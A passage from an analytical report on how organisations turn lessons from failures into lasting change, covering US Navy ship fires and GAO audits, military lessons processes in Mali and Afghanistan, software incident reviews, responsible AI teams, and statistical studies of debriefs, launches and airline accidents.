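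The inquiries are not independent of one another either. Nancy Leveson and Douglas Wiegmann, whom the Columbia Accident Investigation Board consulted, later sat on Baker's panel. So did Admiral Frank Bowman, a former director of Naval Reactors. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* records that he had testified to Congress about his programme as a model for NASA, and that he joined BP's board in November 2010. Haddon-Cave drew parallels between the Nimrod and Columbia accidents. The inquiries' agreement on independent authority may be well founded, but it partly reflects shared experts and examples.

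Later safety records cannot settle the matter, because disasters are rare. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, or about 1.8%. After Columbia it flew 22 more and lost none. If the risk had not changed at all, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been:

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68, or about two in three.

The other two remedies were tested even less on the equipment that failed. The RAF retired its Nimrod patrol aircraft at the end of March 2010, just before the Military Aviation Authority opened, and BP sold the Texas City refinery in 2013.

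## Audits: whether recorded lessons were put into practice

Accident inquiries usually disband soon after they report, but auditors can take the list of recommendations years later and check what happened to each one. The US Navy is a good example because it lost a submarine to fire in 2012, wrote down what to do differently, and then lost a much larger ship to another fire in 2020.

Audits can also help to distinguish three failures that look alike from outside: a lesson may have no owner, an owner who lacks the authority to make the change, or a senior owner who has the authority but moves on to other work before the change is established. A more senior owner would fix a lack of authority, but senior people have many other demands on their time.

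### Two ships lost to fire

In May 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine USS Miami, which was under repair in Maine. The fire did more than $700 million of damage, and the Navy retired the submarine ten years early. In February 2014 the Navy issued a fire safety manual for ships in maintenance. Welders throw sparks during this work, and the ship's own firefighting systems are often switched off. *Navy Ship Fires* (2023), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists nine more major fires on ships in maintenance between 2014 and 2020.

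The last and worst of these fires began on 12 July 2020 in a vehicle storage area on the USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship nearing the end of a long refit in San Diego. It burned for days, spread to 11 of the ship's 14 decks and caused over $3 billion of damage. The Navy retired the ship 17 years early. Investigators concluded that a crew member had started the fire deliberately, but a military judge acquitted the sailor the Navy accused. Whatever the cause, there was plenty to burn, including a contractor's fuelled forklifts, batteries and dozens of large cardboard containers.

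### What became of the earlier lessons

Admiral William Lescher, then the Vice Chief of Naval Operations, asked the fleet commanders why the lessons of earlier fires had not lasted. The U.S. Navy's *Major Fires Review* (2021) studied 14 fires and one serious lapse in fire protection between May 2008 and July 2020. For the review, survey teams also visited 38 ships, where they questioned crews and inspected equipment to see whether the crews followed the manual.

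Earlier investigators had made 71 recommendations about training, about a fifth of the total, which implies roughly 350 altogether. The review team thought some were impractical, but that most of the proposed changes to manuals and instructions were appropriate. However, most of the investigation reports included no formal way to track the recommendations or confirm that anyone had carried them out. Commands were supposed to tell the Naval Safety Center when they had carried out a recommendation, but seldom did. One class of cruiser had three major fires in the same compartment over 30 years, and the fleet had failed to carry out two significant recommendations from an earlier fire.

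New rules did not always reach the people who needed them. Staff at Fleet Forces Command, which runs the Atlantic fleet, searched their files back to 2018 and found no notice of an instruction on major accidents in port. Nine years after the Miami fire, ships still did not follow the manual consistently.

The U.S. Navy review team concluded that no single organisation was responsible both for sharing fire lessons and for confirming that people had acted on them. The Navy had a committee for improving its defences against fire and flooding, the Damage Control Board of Directors, but the team judged it ineffective. The committee did better after the Bonhomme Richard fire, when it tracked a list of urgent orders from the fleet commanders. By the start of the review, commands had reported all but three of the orders complete. The team believed this had made ships safer in the short term, but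 warned that the Navy could lose the lessons again.

The problem went beyond fires. In 2017 two Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. A strategic review that followed, quoted on a U.S. Naval Institute blog, described Navy history as "replete with reports and investigations that contain like findings".

### A board with two senior chairs

The Navy set up a Learning to Action Board in November 2021, chaired by the Vice Chief and the Under Secretary, the department's second-ranking civilian. Chuka and Neill proposed a similar civilian and military pair for Canada. Together, the two chairs could reach almost every part of the Navy. According to GAO, their duties included approving action plans, finding resources and tracking recommendations to completion. A January 2024 charter also required the board to name a single accountable person for each task.

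Seapower (2021) reported that the board would test over time whether the recommendations remained in effect. In its official response to the Bonhomme Richard investigation, the U.S. Navy referred many recommendations to the board and asked for action that "clearly drives problem ownership". It also repeated the investigators' warning that extra requirements do not necessarily solve problems.

In February 2022 the U.S. Navy upgraded its Naval Safety Center to the Naval Safety Command and gave it the lead on safety standards and oversight for everything except nuclear matters. The command assesses how senior headquarters manage risk, checks the teams that certify crews, and inspects ships without warning. It can therefore examine the senior people who set priorities as well as the sailors who carry them out, but the commanders it visits still have to make the changes.

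### The auditors' first visit

GAO's first audit ran from November 2021 to April 2023. Its staff read the Navy's fire investigations, interviewed officials and toured five ships in San Diego and Norfolk, Virginia. They chose ships that were in maintenance, partly because they could watch firefighting training in those places, so the five are examples rather than a representative sample.

GAO found that the Navy still had no consistent process for handling lessons from fires. The Atlantic fleet's headquarters said it kept them in the approved database, but the Pacific Fleet had not yet required its commands to do so. Submarine crews received lessons by email and from a separate website. Some officials saw little need to share lessons more widely, since a lesson might apply to only one ship. Somebody has to compare lessons from many ships to find out whether a particular lesson does.

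The incident database had larger gaps. A 2019 Naval Safety Center study found that about 92% of fires in port during 2017 and 2018 were missing from the official reporting system. The Center's staff found the missing fires in other records, so people in the Navy had known about them. Staff at the maintenance centres said that entering one incident in the newer system could take two to four hours. On one ship, the auditors noticed charring from welding that no one had reported.

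The 92% figure complicates the case for putting a powerful person in charge. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, improving detection helped more than improving decisions when staff found only 20% of problems. The board's chairs could have approved every recommendation they received and still missed most of the small fires that might have warned of a large one.

The Navy also had no organisation analysing how fires affected its operations as a whole. When the auditors asked whether the Navy had service-wide goals for fire training, some officials referred them to colleagues, who gave inconsistent answers. GAO recommended a required process for lessons, a single organisation to analyse the effects of fires, and goals and measures for training. The Navy agreed to all three recommendations, but by December 2025 it had carried out only the one about lessons.

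### Eleven topics and 220 actions

GAO's *Navy Ship Maintenance* (2025) gives the fullest account of the board's results. The board drew up 220 actions under 11 topics. The table shows where they stood in July 2025, four years after the review of earlier fires.

| Topic | Actions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Make the Naval Safety Command deal better with near misses and minor events | 12 | Implemented |
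| Develop a system that corrects ship safety problems before they spread | 6 | Implemented |
| Improve coordination between organisations during maintenance | 9 | Implemented |
| Set up independent oversight of compliance with the fire manual, and revise the manual | 40 | Ongoing |
| Reconcile fire safety practices at public and private shipyards | 43 | Implemented |
| Improve learning across the Navy | 23 | Implemented |
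| Give priority to funding automated fire detection and firefighting systems | 7 | Implemented |
| Remove doubt about who is responsible for fire safety during maintenance | 40 | Implemented |
| Improve compliance with fire protection rules on piers | 16 | Ongoing |
| Improve firefighting schools and career paths | 21 | Implemented |
| Address the risk of arson | 3 | Implemented |

The board counted nine of the 11 topics as implemented once it had transferred each one to the organisation responsible for making the changes. A topic could therefore count as implemented before anyone had shown that ships were safer, or even that crews were working differently. By the standard used here, many of the 164 actions in those nine topics may still have been only lessons identified.

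The unfinished topics include independent oversight of compliance with the manual. The 2021 review found that nobody consistently checked whether people acted on lessons from fires, and four years later the Navy was still working on a remedy.

It is hard to tell how closely the two chairs followed the work after each transfer. GAO does not report how often the board met. It says the board periodically reviewed completed actions and planned to keep assessing whether they had the intended effect, but gives no results from those reviews. In November 2024, 15 months after the Navy issued its revised manual, officials said the Navy was beginning to assess whether the manual's requirements worked.

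### A warning that never reached the board

In July 2019, a year before the fire, the captain of the Bonhomme Richard asked for all work on the ship to stop because of several safety incidents involving the contractor's employees, including a fire. That month, the Navy's maintenance centre in San Diego sent the contractor a corrective action request, a formal demand to fix a breach of contract. The centre gave the request the most severe of four grades, citing a systemic failure to prevent fires on several ships, including the Bonhomme Richard.

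The centre closed the request as "satisfactory" in January 2020. In March it issued a less serious request after a small fire. The Navy lost the ship in July. The centre later sent the same contractor at least five more requests in the two most serious grades, for violations on other ships.

Neither the Navy's investigation of the fire nor its review of earlier fires mentioned the severe warning of July 2019. The board took its topics from those two documents, so it did not prioritize contractor oversight. GAO found the omission by comparing the investigation with the Navy's records of these requests.

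The board was senior enough to act on this problem, but it relied on investigators who had left out the relevant records. It needed someone to question the evidence before it chose its priorities, but an outside body only did so five years after the fire.

### Responsibility without enough power

Three groups of organisations oversee fire safety during maintenance: the regional maintenance centres, the new commands that lead the response to emergencies, and the fleet commands that carry out surprise inspections. In March 2025 all three were short of staff. Together they had filled 65 of the 118 fire safety posts they told auditors they needed, or about 55%. The organisations estimated these needs themselves, and managers have some reason to set such estimates high.

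The shortage was also hard for any of them to solve alone. Separate processes determined staffing for the maintenance centres and the fleet, with no arrangement for sharing people between the two. A freeze on civilian hiring in 2025 then delayed recruitment.

Ships' crews made up part of the shortfall, but they had even less power. A captain is responsible for protecting the ship and can ask a contractor to clear away rubbish or supervise welding properly. If the contractor refuses, the captain has to report this to the maintenance centre, which has the authority to instruct contractors.

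The centre's authority was limited too. Its corrective action requests carried no fines. Maintenance contracts give the Navy other ways to deduct money for poor performance, but the centres needed approval to use them from senior leaders at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees ship maintenance. None of the six contracts that auditors examined for the 2025 report listed safety as a reason for such deductions.

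On those six ships, GAO counted 343 corrective action requests for fire safety between February 2021 and October 2024. Officials said the number partly reflected closer inspection since the Bonhomme Richard fire, so it does not prove that contractors had become more careless. The repeated violations are more worrying. One contractor received 75 requests, mainly about fire safety, and then a letter about how little it had improved. It received 22 more in the next two months. Officials from all four maintenance centres the auditors examined, and five of the six crews, said the requests seldom changed contractors' behaviour for long.

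These people knew about the danger and had a duty to reduce it, but they lacked the authority to make violations expensive, which would have required a change in contracting policy. On one ship, a contracting officer raised the share of payments withheld from the contractor from 1% to 10% for 11 months because of poor supervision and safety concerns. The auditors did not report whether the contractor improved, and the Navy did not try this on the other five ships.

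### From the board to a staff office

Lescher retired in 2022, less than a year after the board began. Such turnover is normal in the Navy's top posts, so the officer who starts a programme will rarely be there to see whether it lasts.

By late 2025, some of the work was moving to another office. GAO recommended that the board study how to make corrective action requests more effective. The Navy agreed that the study was needed but proposed that the Office of Warfighting Advantage do it. That office is part of the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. According to the U.S. Navy, one of its divisions now oversees how commands carry out recommendations from major investigations and checks whether the changes last.

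In May 2026 the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, announced a new service-wide Tiered Learning System. The U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #8* (2026), his message to the fleet, puts the Office of Warfighting Advantage in charge of the system and creates improvement offices in the larger commands. These offices track corrective actions and help find root causes, but Caudle writes that "Commanders own learning." He admits that the Navy has been better at documenting lessons than at making them permanent, and promises to measure how fast it corrects problems and how often failures recur.

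The message does not mention the Learning to Action Board. The board may still meet, and a full-time office is probably better placed to follow 220 actions than two chairs who also run the Navy. But the office was the third body in about six years to take a leading part in following up lessons, after the damage control committee and the board. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the executive director handed over oversight of the lessons programme in less than three years. The Navy's case is less clear, since nobody has shown that the board's chairs lost interest, but old commitments can be lost each time responsibility is transferred.

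Caudle's message also returns ownership to line management, which suits lessons that one commander can act on. The contractor problem involved captains, maintenance centres and the people who write contracts, so it will show whether the new office can get several commanders to act together.

### Five years without a major fire

The strongest evidence in the Navy's favour is that GAO found no major fires on ships in maintenance after July 2020. Before that, the Navy had been having roughly one a year. If such fires occurred at random and the risk had not changed, the chance of going five years without one would have been:

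e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007, or about 1 in 150.

This is much more informative than the shuttle's 22 safe flights after Columbia. Real fires cluster somewhat, with two within a month of each other in 2015 and two more in November 2019, so quiet spells will be longer than the formula implies. Still, the longest gap between major fires from 2012 to 2020 was less than two and a half years.

The risk therefore probably fell, but it is much harder to say what caused the drop. The Navy hired more fire safety officers, rewrote the manual and started surprise inspections, and every crew had seen pictures of a warship burning for days. Some of these changes began before the board existed. GAO, citing officials across the service, says the Navy's actions contributed, but it did not try to separate the board's effect from the rest.

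The clean record is also hard to reconcile with hundreds of recorded violations. Either the new precautions stop small fires from becoming large ones, or some of the violations matter less than they appear to, or the Navy has been lucky. A run of safe landings also reassured Columbia's managers before the shuttle was lost.

### Older audits of lessons databases

GAO had already reported similar problems across the armed services, including the Navy, in 1995. All the services had programmes for recording lessons from training exercises and operations, but units kept repeating many of the same mistakes, including some that could have led troops to fire on their own side. The services did too little to analyse trends, distribute the lessons and check that units had solved the problems.

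A survey reported by GAO in 2002 showed that NASA's programme and project managers did not routinely collect or share lessons, even though NASA had a system for doing so. Ten years later NASA's inspector general found that managers rarely consulted the agency's lessons database or added to it, although its rules directed them to. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California did contribute more regularly.

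The chief engineer's office at headquarters was responsible for the database, but a project manager with a launch date lost little by ignoring it. In 2012 NASA appointed its first chief knowledge officer, Ed Hoffman, who coordinated similar officers at the space centres and in the main programmes. The post gave lessons staff a more senior representative but no authority over project managers, so it could improve the supply of lessons more easily than their use.

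### What auditors can miss

Audits of databases are particularly likely to underestimate informal learning, because an engineer who phones a friend on another project leaves no record to count. GAO heard that shipyards and crews passed on lessons in conversation after fire drills, and some of those conversations may have done more good than a database entry. But informal learning is lost when the people who have it leave. Several key officers on the Bonhomme Richard changed during its refit, and the U.S. Navy review team found that their replacements had received no training in the fire manual when they arrived.

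Auditors also tend to look where something has already gone wrong. GAO's two audits covered a total of 11 ship selections, and neither was designed to compare commands that had strong owners with commands that did not. GAO staff could show that a warning had gone missing or that a post was vacant, but not how many fires a different owner would have prevented.

Another difficulty is that auditors need evidence that an agency has acted, and documents are the easiest evidence to get. In January 2024 the Navy revised its instruction on lessons learned and told the Naval Safety Command to select useful investigation reports and upload them to the database. GAO then counted its 2023 recommendation on sharing lessons as implemented. It said the Navy was now "better positioned" to reduce the risk of costly mistakes, but did not report whether any crew had read the uploaded reports or changed its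 practices.

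## Interviews and field studies: what happens to lessons inside organisations

Researchers who interview people or watch them at work can find out what people achieve through conversations that auditors miss. They can also ask why somebody gave up filing reports.

### What lessons staff had to work with

Tom Dyson, who studies international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, has interviewed British and German military personnel about how their organisations handle lessons. In *The Military as a Learning Organisation* (2019), he relies mainly on management research and uses the interviews to fill gaps. The footnotes cite ten interviews, nine of them at British organisations, so the German evidence is thin. Dyson describes an ideal process but does not test it against a worse one. His book *Organisational Learning and the Modern Army* (2019) compares the British and German armies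 and concludes that the details of a lessons process matter a great deal in wartime.

Dyson's ideal process centres on a team of senior people from the main areas of military activity, who assign each remedy to somebody and follow it until the final check. According to the research he cites, such a team has influence if it controls scarce resources, has formal authority and sits where information passes through, but lessons staff usually have only the information.

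An officer at the British Army's Land Warfare Development Centre told Dyson that a good process makes a problem "severe", "immediate" and "personal". By "personal" the officer meant that ignoring a lesson should put someone's professional reputation at risk. Like Shell's threat to dismiss managers, this could encourage people to hide problems. To avoid this, Dyson suggests tolerating honest mistakes and holding senior people to account only for refusing to learn from them. It may be hard to tell such a refusal from a reasonable decision to spend money elsewhere.

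Dyson also wants responsibility for a lesson to go to whoever has the money, people and expertise to deal with it. He therefore doubts that one central office could run everything. After interviews at joint headquarters in Potsdam and Northwood, he expected armies, navies and air forces to see a single shared process as coming from outside.

The British Army has since created a route for escalating unresolved lessons. In *A Revolution in Military Learning?* (2020), Dyson describes a steering group that directs the work and passes what it cannot resolve to a more senior learning committee, which can take a lesson to the executive committee of the Army Board. The army also replaced one of its lessons groups in 2018 and its successor in 2020, so anyone trying to use the route had to keep up with the changes.

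Lessons staff at lower levels had more basic problems. During the war in Afghanistan, the director of one British Army lessons organisation admitted that it had hundreds of unprocessed "lessons identified". The second-in-command of the army's lessons centre had no information manager and spent a lot of time moving files between computer systems. Some years later, the army's lessons team tried to learn from civilian organisations that do dangerous or fast-changing work, but a lack of resources hindered the effort.

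### Dutch reports from Mali

The Dutch defence ministry set up a lessons branch and a NATO-style process in 2005. *Battlefield knowledge and barracks reality* (Dyson, Tull and van der Vorm, 2025) examines how well they worked during a UN mission in Mali, where Dutch troops served from 2014 to 2019. The interviewees ranged from non-commissioned officers to a general and a ministry official, and included eight commanders.

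The Dutch contribution centred on an intelligence unit that was supposed to analyse Mali's politics, economy and society as well as its armed groups. Dutch forces had worked with the UN in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, but only the individuals involved had retained that experience. Several officers involved in the new unit said, "we forgot how to work with the UN". The unit struggled to cooperate with civilian UN agencies and African contingents, and in December 2017 it merged into the mission's ordinary intelligence staff.

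Lessons stalled at almost every stage. Many never entered the process, because the lessons branch dealt only with commanders. One senior officer said the army had sent hundreds of staff officers abroad over the years but interviewed no more than a few of them. Commanders short of people left lessons posts empty and added the duties to another job.

Reports that did reach headquarters seemed to disappear. Commanders wrote one at the end of each rotation, and all eight said colleagues handed over to one another carefully but the institution above them did not respond. One did not know whether anyone at headquarters or in the ministry was paying attention. Another, who compared Afghanistan with Mali, had seen no change in nine years. Troops rotated every six months while the ministry planned years ahead, so a commander who asked for a change had usually gone home before anyone made it. Dyson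 and colleagues report that by the last rotations, people had almost no motivation left to fill in the forms.

NATO's lessons centre in Lisbon could have offered training and advice. Dutch lessons officers shared little with it because they were afraid of "showing all our laundry", and the centre waited for them to ask.

### How much a commander's interest mattered

Commanders in Mali had a strong interest in adapting but much less in recording what they had learned. Promotion boards did not consider contributions to the lessons process. Commanding a mission was also an important step towards promotion, which encouraged commanders to seek visible achievements. One officer said the head of the intelligence unit had realised that writing analyses for the Dutch head of the mission would help his career more than writing them for the UN force commander.

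A keen commander could still change a good deal within his own unit. One commander had to be unusually firm with his team leaders to get them to concentrate on the local population rather than fighting, and the younger officers adapted well. But even a commander who cared about the wider army and wrote a careful report could not make the ministry answer it. That depended on interest higher up, which the interviews suggest was missing. In an article on how the German armed forces developed doctrine during the Afghan campaign, Dyson similarly stresses the need for active and well-informed civilian oversight.

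Dyson and colleagues think poor learning contributed to the intelligence unit's failure. The unit also faced budget cuts at home, competing demands from its UN partners and the difficulty of bringing Western intelligence methods into a UN force. Dyson and colleagues studied only one mission and had no comparison, so they could not show how much a better lessons process would have helped.

### Software companies after an outage

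Distance and short rotations explain some of the Dutch problems. Neither applies to a software company that reviews its own outage, but lessons stall there too.

In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) analysed 13 published incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and interviewed seven engineers, managers and product managers. The reports listed 50 lessons, of which 29 (58%) came with at least one planned action. Some of the other 21 lessons may have had actions recorded elsewhere, and the engineers may have meant others only to inform later decisions.

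One interviewee thought it unreasonable to expect a team to complete all the work it planned after an outage, because the team also has earlier commitments. Another had seen fixes lead to new incidents. Sillito and Pope call their findings preliminary. Companies choose which incident reports to publish, so the 58% is not an estimate for the industry.

The paper's most telling case began in the winter of 2018, when engineers at a large technology company were discussing an outage that had affected millions of users. A configuration change had triggered it, as such changes often did, and the team had already written its report. Over lunch, the engineers designed a tool to help the whole company manage configuration changes safely. One of them wrote up the design and sent it to management, hoping to get funding. Five years later, nobody had started work on the tool.

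The engineers could fix individual faults in their own systems, but a company-wide tool needed someone with a budget to take responsibility for it.

Sillito and Pope found little sign of any formal process for comparing incidents. In one exception, a manager whose organisation had suffered several bad software releases, each with its own review, told her engineers to read all the reports together and list how their test systems differed from the live ones. An engineer elsewhere had no time for that kind of reading. He thought only one report every two or three weeks was worth his attention, but he couldn't tell in advance which one.

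At another company, six related outages were so severe that reliability took priority over everything else. A crisis can therefore lead everyone to agree on what matters, which is part of what an owner is meant to achieve, but only after serious harm.

### Responsible AI teams

Responsible AI is the industry's name for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work.

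More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are short of people and often have to work to deadlines and budgets set by whoever is building the product. Some studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that companies formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to carry them out, so at best the tests had a nominal owner.

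Practice has improved since the earlier studies, in which fairness testing often depended on individual enthusiasts, some of whom came across a bias by chance. Studies since 2023 describe specialist posts, regular test procedures and internal databases of failures that users have reported. Some employees have performance targets for documentation, but other recent studies found confusion about who was responsible for it. Review boards that could bring in outside opinion were rare, and those that existed often lacked clear authority, money or a link to the main development work.

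Deng and colleagues add that AI companies have limited capacity to learn from failures because they lack the structured incident reviews of older safety-critical industries. They recommend explicit responsibility for outcomes, dedicated staff and a route for raising concerns. This explanation and the recommendations are the reviewers' own judgement. Both fit the studies' findings on resources, but only two of the 161 papers used controlled experiments, so there is little evidence that naming an owner would improve results.

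The figure of 120 papers should also be read with care, because it counts papers that mention a complaint, not companies where the complaint is true. People who work on responsible AI have an obvious reason to think their own work deserves more money. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers of the kind they were reviewing. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues want researchers to look specifically at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose speed and high stakes may produce different problems.

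### What people will tell a researcher

Armed forces and companies decide whether researchers can study them. Before Dyson studied lessons teams, the British Army and the Ministry of Defence reviewed the project for possible harm to the forces' reputation as well as to the participants. The German defence ministry did its own review. British interviewees saw the questions in advance. These precautions may have discouraged some criticism, although nothing in the Dutch interviews suggests that officers held back.

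Martijn van der Vorm, who wrote the Dutch study with two others, is an officer in the army they studied. That probably helped them understand what people meant, but an outsider might have asked different questions. The interview data are confidential, so other researchers cannot check whether the quotations are typical.

People also tend to blame others. Dutch commanders blamed the ministry, and responsible AI staff blamed product managers. The complaints may be fair, but ministry staff might have said that the commanders' reports were vague or asked for things the country could not afford.

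The military studies also share authors. University of Greenwich's *Learning under fire* (2025) lists work on the Portuguese and Ukrainian armed forces from the same research project, with Dyson and Tull among the authors each time. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### Informal networks and formal owners

In Mali, the most effective learning was mostly informal. Incoming troops relied on long handovers and mentors who had served before them. When lives were at risk, local commanders bypassed the lessons process altogether. A colleague who has just done the job can answer questions, knows what has changed since last month and has usually earned some trust.

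Interviews with more than 60 British infantry personnel who served in Helmand, Afghanistan, between 2009 and 2011 show the same preference for personal contacts. Much of the useful material was classified too highly for the army's ordinary network, so officers rang or emailed friends who were already there. Some company-level officers had never heard of the online portal the army had built for them.

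Dyson and colleagues compare this with Julian Orr's study of the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers in the 1980s. Xerox gave them detailed manuals, but the best technicians learned from one another's stories about particular machines and customers, and these stories sometimes contradicted the manuals. A manager who banned this storytelling to enforce the official procedure would probably have made the repairs worse.

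As on the Bonhomme Richard, informal learning left with the people who had it. One Dutch officer described a deputy who had gone on to plan a later rotation and then left the army, taking "all the experience with him". A British company in Helmand built its own spreadsheet of local residents because the official system did not record enough about them, but the spreadsheet was difficult to pass on to the next unit. Friends can also share only what they know how to do, and cannot hire more staff, lengthen a rotation or rewrite a contract.

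*War's Didactics* distinguishes three kinds of change: adjustments that units make for themselves, changes that need the wider organisation's support, and changes that last after a war ends. Informal networks work well for the first kind. The cases below suggest that whether a change had results beyond one team depended on what its advocates controlled.

| Case | Who pushed | What they controlled | What happened |
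|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch helicopter maintenance | The maintenance teams | Their own procedures and records | They built a lessons database, which the central process struggled to use |
| Dutch tactical training | Trainers who worked across units | Assessment during training | They quickly tested whether units applied lessons, and brought people together to fix problems |
| Configuration failures at a technology company | Engineers | Repairs to their own systems | Work on the company-wide tool had not begun after five years |
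| Repeated bad software releases | A manager | Her engineers' time | She ordered a comparison of all the incident reports |

Responsible AI staff make up for their lack of authority by reminding executives of a law, a possible fine or a customer who has asked for an explanation of the system. Executives who had ignored the ethical argument may then fund the work. This method works best where a company already has a legal department that managers listen to. It can also lead to a tool or policy adopted mainly for show, since an executive who wanted only to satisfy the customer can stop once the customer is satisfied.

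The Dutch trainers come closest to combining the two kinds of influence. They knew the units well enough to hear about problems informally, and their official role let them act on what they heard. They could change tactics, but they had no power over the length of a rotation or the number of helicopters in Mali.

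## Statistics and experiments: debriefs, past failures and reporting lines

Field researchers can explain how a lesson stalled on one mission or in one company, but not how often this happens elsewhere. Researchers with larger samples have asked narrower questions: whether teams improve after discussing their own performance, whether airlines and organisations that launch rockets get safer after failures, and whether banks with more independent risk officers did better in a financial crisis. None of them recorded who was accountable for turning findings into changed practice, so their results are only indirect evidence about who should own learning.

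### Debriefs and the teams that hold them

In an after-action review, or debrief, people who have just finished an exercise or a job compare what they meant to do with what happened, work out why the two differed, and agree what to do next time. The US military has held them for decades. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 31 studies containing 46 separate samples. They counted a session as a debrief only if the participants did some of the thinking themselves, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information and aimed to improve rather than to judge. On average, sessions lasted 18 minutes and teams had about five members.

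Debriefed teams and individuals outperformed the comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely performance normally varies. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement. Their percentages match a change in rank, so a team in the middle of the undebriefed group would rise from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. This gain is substantial, but it does not mean that debriefed teams made a quarter fewer mistakes.

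| Samples | Number | Gain in standard deviations | New rank of a middling performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 75th percentile |
| Without three unusually large results | 43 | 0.54 | 71st |
| Real work only | 6 | 0.56 | 71st |
| With an impartial facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 77th |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 60th |

A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a gain of 0.79 standard deviations, according to Muñoz (2022). ACU, an Australian university, rates the earlier evidence as modest in quality because the studies varied in rigour and their results differed widely. Many of those studies did not assign teams at random. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared the same people before and after, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although the samples with a separate control group showed a similar gain.

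Only two samples had no facilitator, so the figures that seem to favour bringing in an outsider are limited evidence. *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) directly compared the two approaches, using 40 operating-room teams in simulated crises. Teams that debriefed themselves improved about as much as teams debriefed by an instructor. A team may therefore be able to manage its own learning from faults it can fix.

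None of this shows that a debrief can change a budget or another department's rules. Researchers measured how well the participants performed, usually in a simulator, and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli list as an open question whether the benefit carries over to people's next team. Their definition of a debrief also excludes sessions meant mainly to judge people, so an executive who used debriefs to decide promotions could not count on the same results.

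### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn* (2010) studies how whole organisations learn. It analyses more than 4,600 orbital launch attempts between 1957 and 2004, of which more than 400 failed. For each launch, it counts the organisation's earlier successes and failures and estimates how each count affected the chance of failure.

Organisations became less likely to fail as they accumulated failures, and other organisations' failures also reduced their risk. Past successes had no detectable effect. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012) quotes the paper's qualification that each organisation's improvement is relative to its own previous record. An organisation that has just failed is not necessarily a safer choice for the next launch than one that has just succeeded.

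Knowledge from failure also seemed to last longer. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89% of it after a year, compared with 34% of what they learned from success. At a constant rate of loss, about 70% of the knowledge from failure would remain after three years. The 34% figure is harder to interpret because the main analysis could not detect learning from success.

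Organisations learned more from big failures than from small ones, and little from near misses. Desai's example of a near miss, in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), is the shuttle foam strike of October 2002. He advises organisations to analyse such events rather than wait for a disaster. The launch data cannot show whether a particular owner would make them do so, because a disaster brings money and senior attention whoever is in charge.

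Desai and Madsen (2022), in *Take Your Time*, extended the launch data to 2017 and found that organisations generally learn more by launching at a faster pace, but benefit from slowing down after a recent failure. This matters for authority because staff responsible for lessons learned usually cannot postpone a launch. Whoever controls the schedule has to agree to the delay, and that person often has the most to lose from it.

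### Airline accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They wanted to know whether an airline learns more when its accidents have many different causes or when the same cause keeps recurring. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured their variety with this formula, where p is the share of causes in each category:

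variety = −Σ p ln p

An accident caused by two mechanical faults and a pilot's error scores 0.64. If one of the mechanical faults had been a maintenance error instead, the score would be 1.10.

Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across events predicted about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.1. The number of past events also predicted improvement, but more weakly.

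An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety might help. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines. The airline examined the two mistakes together and found that the pilot and the crew had both been hurrying to get flights out on time. Considered separately, the mistakes were carelessness by different people, so somebody had to look across flying and maintenance to see the shared cause. The remedy meant changing a priority that applied to both.

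Varied causes did not help the 12 largest airlines, which seemed to learn from the whole industry's experience. Haunschild and Sullivan had expected complex organisations to learn less from complicated accidents, partly because powerful people steer investigations to protect themselves and partly because departments know little about one another's work. Both reasons would support giving the job to someone with authority across departments. But the study did not measure internal politics, and the largest airlines already had the lowest rate of accidents and incidents, so they had less room to improve. Haunschild and Sullivan also suggest that large airlines are more likely to have specialist departments that study the industry's accidents, but they did not check which airlines had one.

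The study's statistical model fitted best when it covered three years and gave the previous year's events full weight, those of the year before that two-thirds, and the oldest a third. This suggests that experience loses value fairly quickly, but the study gives no simple rate of forgetting, and its main findings hardly changed under other weightings.

### A flaw in the standard method

Many studies of learning from failure use a formula of this kind:

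chance of failure = a + b × past successes + c × past failures

If an organisation learns from its failures, c should be negative. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried the formula on invented data in which nobody learned anything. Each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failing, whatever had happened before. In their worked example, each past failure still appeared to cut the risk of another by about three percentage points.

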